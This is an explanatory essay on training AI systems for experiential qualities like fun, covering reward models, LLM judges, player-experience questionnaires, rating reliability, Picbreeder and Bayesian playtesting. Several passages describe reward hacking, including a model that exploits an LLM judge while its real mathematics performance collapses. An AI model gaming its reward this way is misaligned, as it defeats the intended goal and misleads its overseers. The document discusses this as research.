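# Training AI for Fun, Beauty and Clarity When Only Users Can Judge the Result

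## Qualities that exist only in the user's experience

An experiential quality is how something feels to the person using it, such as the fun of a game, the pleasure a picture gives, or the sense that an explanation has made something clear. These qualities pose a practical problem for AI because the most productive recent way of improving AI systems relies on programs that can tell a good answer from a bad one, and it is unclear whether any program can tell a fun game from a dull one.

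If a user asks an AI system for a function that sorts a list of numbers, a programmer can run the function on a few hundred test lists and compare each output with the right order. The tests take milliseconds, and any two programmers will agree about the result. If the user asks for a small game that is fun, a program can confirm that the game starts, does not crash and can be won, but a game could pass all these checks and still be one that nobody wants to play twice. Someone has to play the game to find out whether it is fun, and the next player may disagree.

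### How a score trains a system

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, using a score to guide it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a language model (a system that generates text) writes several answers to a prompt and a scorer gives each one a number. The training procedure subtracts the group's average from each score, then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less so. For example, if the model writes eight sorting functions, and two pass the tests and score 1 while six fail and score 0, the average is 0.25. Each success then gets a push of +0.75 and each failure a push of −0.25. The procedure uses no information about an answer's quality except the score, so it pushes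 as hard toward a bad answer as toward a good one with the same score. If all eight answers get the same score, none differs from the average and there is no push.

A verifiable reward is a score from a program that checks the answer, such as a set of unit tests or a proof checker. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described training on such rewards as the major new stage developers added in 2025. This training has worked best in mathematics and code. Open-ended writing has no comparable checker, and according to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models optimized without one tend to produce fluent but low-quality text.

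In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions are easy to rank. Writing a sorting program has all five, since programs can be ranked by how many tests they pass. Fun does badly on the first four, because players disagree, a session takes minutes or hours, every session uses up somebody's time, and a verdict can shift with the player's mood. Ranking is somewhat easier, since a player who could not put a number on either of two games can often say which was more fun.

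Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, builds on that ability. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers therefore show people pairs of outputs and record which one they prefer. They then fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices, so that it tends to give the preferred output the higher score. During training, the reward model scores outputs in place of people, and it can score far more than they could look at.

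Another stand-in is an LLM judge, a language model that a developer prompts or trains to score outputs in place of a person. Developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of separate criteria that replaces a single overall verdict. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, ask that the criteria be explicit, organized, independent of one another and checkable in a reproducible way. A rubric for a board game might ask whether a round ends within ten minutes and whether a player who is behind at the halfway point can still win. Both questions have answers, but a game that does well on both may still not be fun.

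All of these scorers are proxies, meaning measurable quantities that training optimizes in place of the quality people want. Ackermann and colleagues rightly count program-written checks among them, alongside reward models and LLM judges. The unit tests for a sorting function stand in for correct behavior on every possible list, but a function that merely stored the answers to the test lists would also pass. When a model learns to exploit a gap like this, its proxy score rises while the quality it stands for stays flat or gets worse, which is called reward hacking. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) cites several studies in which models exploited flaws in program-checked rewards, so verifiable rewards can be hacked too. But a programmer who finds a hole in the sorting tests can write better ones from an exact statement of the goal, whereas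 no such statement exists for fun, so the only recourse is to ask more players.

### Hard to compute, hard to quantify

The complaint that no program can test for fun conflates two difficulties. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes questions that are hard to compute from questions that are hard to quantify. A question is hard to compute when its meaning is clear but answering it takes a lot of calculation. A question is hard to quantify when people must first decide what to measure and how much each part should count.

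Determining whether a game is cooperative or competitive is easy on both counts. Checking a proof is nearly as easy, provided that someone has written it in a formal language. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean, a proof assistant that dates from 2013, reduces the need for mathematicians to check each other's work by hand. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported that the company had formulated its results fully in Lean. Such a proof is extremely hard to find, but checking that it is valid only requires running the checker. The checker can't determine whether a mathematician will enjoy reading the proof.

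Fairness is fairly easy to quantify but hard to compute. Collins and colleagues measure the fairness of a two-player game by its expected payoff, which is the chance that the first player wins minus the chance that the first player loses. A payoff of 0 means the game is even, and a payoff of 1 means the first player is certain to win. Computing the payoff can take a long search. To estimate the best-play result of a single small grid game, the team had a search program play it fifty times, which took over an hour on average and went through more than seven million nodes of the game tree. Quantifying fairness also requires a choice between assuming perfect play and assuming the reasonable play of ordinary people.

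Some problems are easy to calculate but depend on difficult value judgments. For example, adding up the value of lives saved and artworks lost is trivial once somebody has assigned the values, so the whole difficulty is in assigning them.

Fun is hard both to define and to calculate. An evaluator has to choose the factors that matter (perhaps balance, length and strategic depth), work out how the game does on each, and combine the results. Collins and colleagues asked people to rate the fun of grid games from 0 to 100, using whatever definition of fun they wished. For one game the team highlighted, the ratings fell into two clusters. Their average would suggest a middling game, which few of the raters thought it was. Faster computers help with the calculation, but not with deciding which group to please.

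### From rules to behavior to feeling

Game designers have the same problem, because they want players to feel something but can change only the rules. The framework they most often use to think about this gap comes from *MDA*, a 2004 paper by Hunicke, LeBlanc and Zubek that grew out of a workshop at the Game Developers Conference. A chapter of a Chemeketa college course, also titled *MDA*, describes the paper as one of the few academic papers that became widely known in the game industry.

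MDA stands for mechanics, dynamics and aesthetics. Mechanics are the game's components at the level of data and algorithms, or roughly its rules. Dynamics are how those rules behave when the game runs, as they respond over time to the players and to each other. Aesthetics are the desirable emotional responses the game evokes in the player. A designer writes the mechanics, which give rise to dynamics, which lead to aesthetics, while a player encounters the aesthetics first.

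Hunicke and colleagues prefer to replace the word "fun" with eight more specific terms, including challenge, fellowship, discovery and submission (the game as a pastime). They describe each game as a mixture of these. In the party game Charades, fellowship matters more than challenge, while challenge is a main element of the shooting game Quake. They state that no formula gives the combination and proportions that will result in fun.

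Their worked example is Monopoly. The rules let a player who owns property collect money from those who land on it. This creates a feedback loop in which the leaders grow richer and can charge the others more, while the poor grow poorer. As the gap widens, only a few players still care how the game ends and the tension disappears, although nothing in the rules describes this boredom. Hunicke and colleagues suggest subsidies for poor players or taxes on rich ones, but note that if the taxes need complicated sums, players may lose track of who is ahead and stop caring for that reason instead. Because a fix that works on the dynamics can fail on the aesthetics, their last step is to playtest, which means having people play the unfinished game so that its designers can learn what playing it is like.

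In a much smaller game from the Collins collection, two players take turns placing pieces on a 3×3 grid. Three in a row wins, and the first player places two pieces on the opening turn. It is clear from the rules that the first player has an advantage, but not how large it is until you play the game out. The first player takes the center and a corner, and the second player has to block the opposite corner. The first player then takes another corner, which threatens two lines at once. The second player can block only one of them, so the first player can always win on their third turn. The people who judged the game from its description missed this, or at least were unsure of it, and estimated the payoff at 0.54 on average when the true value is 1.

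A computer can work all of that out, but the results don't settle how the game will feel to the players. Two adults who have spotted the trick have nothing left to play. Under the same rules, and with the same winning moves, a small child who gets the first move against a parent might ask for ten more rounds and enjoy them because of the imbalance that spoils the game for the adults.

Experienced designers can also misjudge what players will find fun. In *Why No AI Games?*, the game designer Frank Lantz describes an idea for a party game in which players say what their characters do and an AI decides who survives. Lantz built a prototype, playtested it and found that it wasn't fun. Another team's game based on the same idea, Death by AI, apparently became a viral hit, and Lantz acknowledges that he may have missed something.

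### Three claims about automated judging

The claim that no automated check can judge fun may mean that no program can define fun, predict what people will say about it, or produce a score that is safe to optimize against. The evidence may support some of these claims and not others. A program might accurately predict what people will call fun even if nobody can define it, and its predictions might still make a bad training target.

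The claim about definition has the most support from theory. Shields, Mateas and Melcer (2024), in *Towards Qualia-Driven Game Design*, argue that many desirable traits of games are not inherently measurable because they depend on the player's perspective. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some possible "true" standard of quality with which the list has zero correlation. They take this as a basic limit on fixed rubrics, but the theorem does not show that the fun of small board games is such a standard. Their results on a set of expert legal tasks are stronger evidence. Rubric scores recovered the quality ranking with a correlation of only 0.150, where 1 would be a perfect match, while direct comparison of pairs reached 0.908. Judges who compared whole pieces of work picked up something that the criteria had left out.

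Predicting what someone will like doesn't require a definition of quality. A friend who knows your taste can often tell whether you will like a film without having a theory of what makes films good. Shields and colleagues have doubts about metrics, but accept that designers can quantify players' reports and use them in software. Gwern's *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* reprints a passage in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a neural network that learns the artistic preferences of hundreds of experts. Aaronson remarks that how well it would perform is an empirical question outside mathematics. The answer may differ between jokes and pictures, and between one person's verdict and the average of a crowd. Disagreement among people also limits how accurate predictions can be, since no single score can match two raters who contradict each other.

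Gwern's experiment from 2019 and 2020 illustrates the difference between predicting ratings and optimizing for them. Gwern assumed that nobody can write a simple rule for good poetry or music, so he collected about 7,400 ratings, fitted a reward model to them and trained the language model GPT-2 to score well on it. In a blind comparison, the trained version's music won only 93 of 210 pairings. Gwern suspected that there were too few ratings and noted that the reward model seemed easy to exploit. The experiment used one listener and a small, old model, so it is weak evidence about what is possible now, but the problem is general. A reward model learns from the outputs of an earlier system, and training then moves the outputs toward whatever the reward model scores highest, including its mistakes. Accuracy on ordinary outputs therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on the outputs that training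 produces.

The same thing can happen where a right answer exists. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics problems, with another small language model as the judge. Although the judge had the correct answers, the model learned to exploit it, and the model's true performance collapsed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger optimization and more capable models widened the gap between the proxy and the intended reward. To counter this, developers can penalize the system for drifting far from where it started, or collect fresh human judgments as its outputs change. Ackermann and colleagues prevented the collapse in their own setting by steering training away from narrow peaks in the score. Whether a score is safe to optimize depends partly on how strongly training optimizes it and on whether anyone checks the results by other means.

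Scores for experiential qualities are especially hard to check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for hacking by having a panel of three stronger models rescore the same outputs, and counts a criterion as met only when all three agree. The paper describes the panel as a stronger reference, not the truth, and the panel's members could be compared with human graders in medicine and science. To check a score for fun in the same way, someone has to ask new players whether they had fun.

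## How an experience is measured

The simplest way to find out whether people had fun is to ask them. But a yes or no doesn't show a designer what to change, and two players who both say yes may have enjoyed different things.

### Questionnaires

Game researchers tend to ask about parts of the experience separately. In the Player Experience Inventory (PXI), players rate how far they agree with 30 statements on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. *Development and validation of the player experience inventory* (Vanden Abeele, Spiel and colleagues, 2020) groups the statements into ten sets of three, each measuring one part of the experience. Five parts are immediate results of the design: ease of control, challenge (whether the difficulty matches the player's skill), progress feedback, clear goals and rules, and audiovisual appeal. The other five are more emotional: meaning, immersion, mastery,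 curiosity and autonomy. A player who answers 1, 2 and 3 to the mastery statements gets a mastery score of 2, the average. If mastery is low, the designer can check whether control or feedback is low too.

Averaging three answers makes sense only if the three statements measure the same thing. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which finds the answers that rise and fall together across people. Someone who agrees with one mastery statement should tend to agree with the other two, and less reliably with the statements about curiosity. Vanden Abeele and colleagues began their survey with 52 statements and dropped the ones that fitted badly until three were left for each part. The ten-part structure also fitted the answers from new samples, with 529 participants in all.

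Popular questionnaires can fail this check. The Game Experience Questionnaire (GEQ) is meant to measure seven things, including flow, tension and competence. Researchers used it widely although its makers never formally published it. *Systematic Review and Validation of the Game Experience Questionnaire* (Law, Brühlmann and Mekler, 2018) reviewed 73 publications that had used it, tested it on 633 people and found no evidence for the seven-part structure. The answers may still contain information, but a study that reports higher "flow" on the GEQ may not have separated flow from the other feelings. Kayser, Perrig and Brühlmann (2021) had a similar result with a questionnaire from the game company Ubisoft. The answers of 369 players fitted its three-part structure poorly, and six or seven parts described them better.

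The PXI has done better when other researchers tested it. In *Independent Validation of the Player Experience Inventory* (2024), a preregistered study, Perrig, Scharowski and colleagues collected answers from 1,518 players. The results mostly favored the PXI, though the immersion statements caused problems. The ten-part structure fitted best, or eleven parts if researchers add three statements about enjoyment. It fitted better than a structure with one general "player experience" factor, which is a reason not to add the parts up. *Harness-of-Harness* (2026), which uses the PXI to evaluate a playtest, accordingly gives a separate average for each part and no total. *Movie2Game-Bench* (2026), a test of games that AI systems adapt from films, instead averages the answers to a 24-item questionnaire and converts the result to a single score from 0 to 100. AI players supply the answers for that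 score, but ten people also completed 100 playthroughs with the same questionnaire. A single score is convenient for ranking systems, but a game with good controls and a dull story can get the same score as one with poor controls and a good story.

Even a sound questionnaire measures only what its makers include. Vanden Abeele and colleagues left out social interaction and narrative because many games have neither, so the PXI would miss most of what makes Charades fun. Some people also agree with nearly any statement. The usual remedy is to pair opposite statements, as *Beyond Asking* (2026) does in a study of a shooting game. Players rate their agreement with "I can steadily avoid most of them", which refers to dense bullets, and with a statement that they get hit because they react too slowly. The researchers reverse the second rating before averaging, so a player who fully agrees with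 both statements scores at the midpoint of the scale.

### Ratings and rankings

Most questionnaires collect ratings, but Yannakakis and Martínez (2015), in *Ratings are Overrated!*, argue that researchers should mostly collect rankings instead. They object first that people use scales differently. Two players can find a game equally easy to control, yet one marks "very easy" and the other "extremely easy". They also point out that the numbers on a scale only show order, so averaging them means assuming, without evidence, that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Ratings also depend on the order of presentation, and later versions in a series often get higher marks. Yannakakis and Martínez cite a comparison on two datasets in which the same people gave both ratings and rankings, and the ratings were less consistent and showed stronger order effects.

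Averaging the ratings and counting how many players prefer each game can produce different winners. Suppose two players rate game A at 4 and game B at 3, while a third rates A at 1 and B at 5. B has the higher average, 3.67 to 3, but two of the three players rate A higher. The average is the better summary if the third player's four-point gap reflects a much stronger feeling than the others' one-point gaps. If that player just tends to use the ends of the scale, the count is better.

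Rankings discard how strongly anyone feels. They also can't show whether either game is any good, since a player can prefer the less boring of two boring games. Yannakakis and Martínez concede that faulty memory and self-deception affect rankings as well as ratings. When a player can try only one version, ratings may be the only option. If each player has rated several, they recommend converting each player's ratings into a ranking and never comparing ratings between players. Although they favor rankings, they also report that on one dataset, a standard correlation that treats ratings as ordinary numbers performed well compared with one that uses only their order. Averaging ratings is therefore risky, but it doesn't always seriously distort the results.

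### Curves drawn while rewatching

A questionnaire at the end of a session gives one answer for the whole session, so it can't show which moment was dull. In *RankTrace*, Lopes, Yannakakis and Liapis (2017) had players watch a video of their own game and turn a wheel up or down as their remembered tension rose or fell. The tool recorded the wheel's position four times a second and plotted it live as a curve on the screen. The curve had no upper or lower limit, so players who had marked one scare as very tense could still mark the next one higher.

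Fourteen people played a horror game set in a haunted manor, and 40 of their sessions gave usable data. A bracelet measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, and Lopes and colleagues judged the tension curves against the short bursts in conductance that follow an event. They cut each curve into windows, starting when the player entered a room. The average height of the curve in a window had almost no relation to the bursts, with rank correlations between −0.08 and 0.06. The average slope, or how steeply the tension rose or fell on balance, correlated better, at 0.05 to 0.19.

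Even the best of these is weak, since a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation. The experiment supports focusing on how such curves change more than on how high they are, but it did not compare the unbounded wheel with a bounded one. *PAGAN*, an online tool for the same kind of task, provides separate support, because different people's curves agreed more when the scale was unbounded and researchers analyzed the changes. Researchers have since collected larger sets of these curves, including the AGAIN corpus of players' excitement.

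### Sensors and behavior

A sensor can record a reaction without interrupting the player, but a racing heart can accompany either delight or panic. Lopes and colleagues used skin conductance as the ground truth for tension, which is reasonable for a horror game, but the signal is harder to interpret in other games. Vanden Abeele and colleagues ask whether sweatier palms also mean more immersion, and conclude that researchers still need players' own reports to interpret such data. In *Can You Keep Calm?* (2025), the player's heart rate controls the game, but the researchers also gave players the PXI and a mood questionnaire after each session.

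Behavior is also ambiguous. A computer can log how long people play, when they quit and whether they start again, at almost no cost per player. But a long session may mean that someone is absorbed, or that they are stuck and unwilling to give up, and a player who quits after five minutes may have been interrupted. Starting another round is better evidence of enjoyment because it takes more of the player's time, but people also return out of habit or to collect a daily prize. The difference between habit and enjoyment matters more if a company trains a system on whether users come back. Small game studios often combine logs with watching people play, according to *Experimentation Practices in Indie Game Startups* (2026). An observer can see where a player gets stuck or misunderstands a rule, and can follow up with an interview, though interviews take a lot of time.

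*Atari Games Challenge* (Jarma Montoya, Manca and colleagues, 2026) combined nearly all of these methods. Nineteen students each played three old Atari games at three difficulty levels, in nine two-minute rounds. After every round they answered a ten-question version of the PXI. The researchers logged the state of the game, recorded brain activity and eye movements, and afterwards had the players watch videos of their rounds and describe what they had been thinking. They have so far analyzed the scores, the answers and the comments, but not the brain and eye recordings.

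Only one game's scores were a decent guide to how players felt. In Boxing, where players simply try to land punches, higher scores went with a stronger sense of mastery. In Turmoil, a shooting game, harder levels felt better matched to the players' skill, but their results (points adjusted for deaths) had no visible connection with that feeling. This may be because many players, judging by their comments, ignored the score and gauged the difficulty by the number of enemies on the screen. In Word Zapper, a spelling game, difficulty had no clear effect on any of the three feelings the researchers examined, but the comments showed that many players had misunderstood the rules. Without those comments, this result could have looked like evidence that difficulty doesn't matter.

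Jarma Montoya and colleagues also suggest that the score explains why both practice and difficulty changed players' sense of mastery in Boxing. This fits the results for practice, since scores rose by about 25% with each session and mastery rose too, but not those for difficulty, since harder levels went with slightly higher scores and a lower sense of mastery. The analysis also did not fully account for each player contributing several rounds, so its uncertainty ranges are probably too narrow. The most useful lesson from this pilot study is that the same kind of log can track a feeling in one game but not in another.

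### When people judge, and what sways them

In some studies, people rate games they haven't played. In *Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development* (2026), twelve people watched short clips of AI-made versions of 30 games and rated, among other things, how willing they would be to try each one. Willingness to try a game is a fair measure of whether it attracts people, but viewers can't tell from a clip whether the controls feel right or whether the third level is tedious.

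Asking players how they feel during a game records the feeling as it happens but also interrupts it. Asking afterwards relies on memory, which tends to give extra weight to the most intense moment and the last one. *Peak-End Effects on Player Experience in Casual Games* (2016) tested this by changing the order of easy and hard stretches in otherwise identical games. The order strongly affected how challenging players remembered the game to be. Its effect on fun and on the wish to play again was sometimes significant in the expected direction and sometimes not, but it never went in the opposite direction. A designer could therefore raise scores a little by moving the best part to the end. Whether that is cheating depends on what the scores are for, since people decide whether to play again based on what they remember. *Exploring Peak-end Effects in Player Affect Through Hearthstone* compared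 the two kinds of report directly by having 26 people report their feelings during two games of an online card game and again 24 hours later.

The delay matters for questionnaires too. Of the 529 people whose answers supported the PXI, 366 rated a game from memory and 163 had just played. Perrig and colleagues also asked about a recent or memorable experience, which probably favors games that left a strong impression.

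People can rate a product more highly just because they think it is new. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots that differed only in looks and in a label, "old" or "new". Up to 77% preferred the one labeled "new". People also missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse.

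Real novelty also wears off. *Overcoming the novelty effect in online gamified learning systems* reports that students are commonly very active when a course introduces game elements, then less so a few weeks later. *Gamification suffers from the novelty effect but benefits from the familiarization effect* (2022), which followed students over time, found that familiarity can also help. Ratings from a single early session can therefore be too high for a shallow game and too low for one that takes time to learn.

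Politeness can also distort what people say about an experience. For *"Yours is Better!"* (2012), Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, India. In one experiment, the interviewer played the same 21-second music video on two identical phones and mentioned that one of them used the interviewer's own new video player. People were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer that phone. The ratio rose to five with a foreign interviewer who needed a translator, and rickshaw drivers then preferred the interviewer's version even when the researchers had visibly degraded it. The social distance in these interviews was unusually large, so the numbers may not carry over to a playtest among friends, but *Experimentation Practices in Indie Game Startups* also reports that players criticize less when they know they are talking to the developer. Watching them play helps if the developer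 doesn't give hints. Hiding who made which version is another precaution.

### How far people agree

If people's verdicts contain a lot of noise, no predictor can match them closely. Researchers often measure the noise through split-half agreement. Suppose 40 people rate the fun of the same 100 games. A researcher divides the people at random into two groups of 20, averages each game's ratings within each group, and correlates the two lists of averages. The correlation is high when both lists mostly reflect the same differences between games, and it falls as the averages depend more on who happened to be in each group.

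Suppose the correlation between the two groups of 20 is 0.6. The average of all 40 people is more reliable than the average of either group, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives its reliability as 2r/(1 + r), which here is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. So about 75% of the variation in the 100 average ratings comes from differences between the games that would persist if similar people rated them, and 25% comes from chance.

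A perfect predictor would match the lasting differences exactly but could not predict the chance part, so its correlation with the observed averages would be the square root of the 0.75 reliability, or about 0.87. If a developer reports a correlation of 0.95 on these ratings, the result probably comes from luck or from a model that already had access to the ratings it was supposed to predict. Collecting more ratings raises the limit. With 80 people, the reliability would be about 0.86 and the limit about 0.93.

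The same logic limits predictions of a single choice. If 70% of people prefer game A to game B, a program that has no information about the individual can do no better than predict A every time, which is right 70% of the time. Two people picked at random would agree less often, 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A program that has information about each person's taste can do better than 70%, but how consistently that person would answer if asked again limits its accuracy.

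The two halves can agree closely even if the ratings don't measure fun. If all 40 people are being polite to the designer, both halves' ratings will reflect that politeness. The halves can also agree closely when the audience is split. In the grid game whose fun ratings fell into two clusters, two large random groups would include similar proportions of each cluster and give nearly the same average.

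### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose a developer changes a game and wants to know whether players prefer the new version. In truth 55% of them do and 45% prefer the old one. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this (the power of the test), while accepting a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. The required number of comparisons is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780.

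The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and the 0.05 is the distance between 55% and an even split. With 780 comparisons, chance alone would seldom move an even split beyond 53.5%, so the developer can treat anything above that threshold as a real preference. A true 55% preference would exceed it about four times in five. With only 100 comparisons, the threshold would be almost 60%, and the developer would miss the preference about five times in six. A 60 to 40 preference needs only about 190 comparisons, because doubling the distance from an even split cuts the number to roughly a quarter.

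If each comparison involves ten minutes with each version, 780 of them take 260 hours of play. The comparisons must also be independent, so ten each from 78 people would not be enough, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between the choices of the same person, the developer would need nearly twice as many comparisons. Gwern's 93 wins in 210 pairings fall just within the range that an even contest would often produce, so they don't show that training made the music worse.

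More comparisons reduce random error but not bias. A "new" label can draw up to 77% of people to one of two identical products, a far larger effect than the 55 to 45 preference the developer is looking for. If players know which version is new, 780 comparisons could give a convincing result in favor of a change that made no difference.

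## Letting people steer the search directly

A designer who needs 780 comparisons to judge one small change can't test every possible change that way. Using each reaction to decide what people should try next takes less testing, because they spend most of their time on promising variants. These methods don't require anyone to define fun, but each step needs a person's reaction before the next can begin.

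### Breeding variants by eye

Interactive evolution works like breeding roses or dogs. A program shows a person a set of random variants, the person picks the ones they like, and the program combines and slightly alters the picks to make the next set. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of about 250 papers, defines it as evolutionary search in which a human user replaces the fitness function, the formula that normally scores each candidate. Applications range from music and computer graphics to fitting hearing aids, where only the wearer can tell whether a setting sounds right.

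The method suits people who can recognize a good result but can't produce one. In one experiment that Takagi describes, people set three lights in a computer-generated scene, either by hand or by picking from evolved variants, so that an actress made a particular impression. Picking helped people with little or no lighting experience but gave experienced designers no significant advantage, because they knew what they wanted and could set the lights directly.

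People's choices don't have to be perfectly consistent. Takagi cites simulations in which noise based on measured fluctuations in human judgment had little effect on the search. The search also only has to get close to the best output, because any output the person can't tell apart from it will do just as well.

The main obstacle is fatigue. Takagi reports that a person can usually manage at most 10 or 20 rounds, while an automated search can run for thousands. Each set of images must also be small enough to fit on one screen. Sounds and films are even harder to compare, because people encounter them one at a time and have to remember the earlier ones.

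One remedy is to have the user judge only a few representative candidates and let a program estimate the scores of the rest. *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation* (Suga, Ogata and Sugano, 2008) tested this with people interacting with a robot. The method kept the candidates diverse and the users interested, but the users' preferences changed easily during the interaction, so estimates based on their early choices may be out of date a few rounds later.

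### Picbreeder and the search without a target

Another remedy is to share the work. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a website, opened in 2007, where users bred images and published the ones they liked. Anyone could then branch a published image by breeding further from a copy of it. A small network of mathematical functions draws each image by computing the brightness of each point from its position and its distance from the center. Random changes alter the strength of the network's connections or add functions, so the images can become more intricate over the generations.

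Within three years, users had published over 7,500 images, 88% of them branched from earlier ones. The average published image took about 20 generations in its final session, roughly the limit that Takagi gives for one person, but about 151 in total. Fewer than 2% of the 763 top-rated images took 20 generations or fewer in total.

Ten people, about 2% of Picbreeder's registered users, published over half of the top-rated images, and most visitors showed little interest in breeding images. Secretan and colleagues also concede that the results were not as good as those of expert artists. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that after seven years the site had almost 10,000 images and just over 1,000 users.

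Picbreeder also became evidence for a stronger claim, that people can reach some results only if they aren't aiming for them. The site's best-known image is a skull, whose ancestors looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish. Users picked those images because they liked them, not because they wanted a skull. Someone looking for a skull would probably have rejected the donut.

Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested this in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* by trying to breed six Picbreeder images again, this time as targets. They kept the site's software but replaced the person with a pixel-by-pixel score of how closely each candidate matched the target. They also raised the number of candidates per generation from 15 to 150, allowed up to 30,000 generations, and ran the search 20 times for each target.

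| Target image | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Even the successful runs produced clumsy networks. The original crescent used 7 functions, while the copies averaged about 20, because the search had patched the image together piece by piece.

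Woolley and Stanley answer the objection that the matching score was crude by arguing that a better one would do more harm, since it would penalize the donut even more heavily for not looking like a skull. They also report that Picbreeder users who arrive with a particular image in mind often find the site frustrating. This suggests that the trouble comes from having a fixed target, whether a program or a person selects the images.

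However, the comparison is less fair than it looks. The 74 generations that led to the skull contained only about 1,100 images, against 4.5 million in a full automated run, but those 1,100 come only from the line that happened to succeed. Users were exploring thousands of other lines at the same time. Any interesting image counted as a success, whether or not it was a skull, and finding something good is much easier than finding one particular thing, with or without a person guiding the search.

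The experiment is therefore good evidence against specifying the finished product in advance, but weaker evidence against scoring fun. A fun score doesn't require a game to resemble any particular game. It would fail in the same way only if the steps toward a fun game were dull. That can happen, for example, when a new rule adds nothing until a second rule gives players a reason to use it. A program that keeps only the highest-scoring version would delete the first rule, though a designer who is playing around might keep it out of curiosity.

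### From pictures to games and tools

Images are an unusually easy case because a person can judge one at a glance. If a set of 15 takes half a minute, then 20 rounds take ten minutes. Suppose instead that each candidate is a game, and that judging it takes ten minutes of play:

20 rounds × 15 candidates × 10 minutes = 3,000 minutes = 50 hours.

A single round takes two and a half hours. By the end, the player is more tired and more practiced than at the start, and has to compare the last game with one played more than two hours earlier. Fifteen players could finish a round in ten minutes by playing one game each, but the total would still be 50 hours. Nobody would have played two games to compare, so the designer would have to rely on ratings from people who may use the scale differently.

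Games also break more easily than pictures, because a small rule change can make a game impossible to win or, as with the extra opening piece on the 3×3 grid, impossible to lose. Automated checks can at least discard the broken games before anyone spends ten minutes playing one.

Some games infer players' preferences from ordinary play, so nobody has to stop to judge anything. The space shooter Galactic Arms Race breeds new weapons from the ones players fire most. However, players may fire a weapon because it is strong, not because they enjoy it. The approach also works better for part of a game than for a whole game, since players will put up with a bad gun if the rest of the game is good.

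So it matters in practice whether people enjoy the judging. *Boosting Interactive Evolution Using Human Computation* describes Picbreeder's approach as promising for tasks that are enjoyable in themselves, such as breeding images or music, but limited elsewhere because the task has to keep drawing people back. Although people enjoy playing games, they don't enjoy playing many dull variants of an unfinished one.

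Someone using a drawing program often has a task, and a developer can measure how fast they finish it. But *Designing for Playfulness in Human-AI Authoring Tools* (Liapis, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2023) argues that people often use AI authoring tools playfully, with no set task, and that even professionals turn to image generators for inspiration. A tool tuned only for speed could be worse for these users. The position paper proposes designs without testing them, so it gives a reason to let users play around with a tool but doesn't measure how much that would improve the tool.

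Search can also run in the background while a designer works. In Koyama and Goto's *BO as Assistant*, a program tracks how a designer moves the sliders that control a design, estimates what the designer wants, and offers suggestions that the designer can use or ignore. The designer never has to judge a full set of candidates and can still explore freely.

### Choosing the next playtest

The "BO" in that title stands for Bayesian optimization, a way to choose the most useful next trial. It starts with a few trials, such as three versions of a game with different gaps between the obstacles. The program then fits a surrogate, a statistical model that quickly predicts how people would react to versions nobody has tried. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings get similar reactions. For any setting x, it gives a prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which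 is small near settings people have tried and large far from them.

The program then needs a rule for picking the next trial. A common one, the upper confidence bound, picks the setting with the highest value of

μ(x) + κσ(x),

where κ controls how much the program favors uncertain settings. Suppose that the surrogate predicts people will play version A for 6 minutes, with an uncertainty of 0.5, and version B for 5 minutes, with an uncertainty of 2. With κ = 1, A gets 6.5 and B gets 7, so the next player gets B, even though A has the better prediction. If that player stops after 3 minutes, the program refits the surrogate. Its prediction for B and similar versions falls, the uncertainty around B shrinks, and A probably comes next. The loop continues until the designer runs out of players or the predictions stop changing much.

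Khajah and colleagues used this loop on real players in *Designing Engaging Games Using Bayesian Optimization* (2016). They paid people to try a game for a few minutes, then let them quit or continue without further pay. According to *Fast Game Content Adaptation Through Bayesian-based Player Modelling* (2021), the aim was to maximize this unpaid playing time by adjusting settings of Flappy Bird and Spring Ninja, such as the distance between pipes and the size of the gaps. Khajah and colleagues also asked players how long they thought others would play, and gave them a survey.

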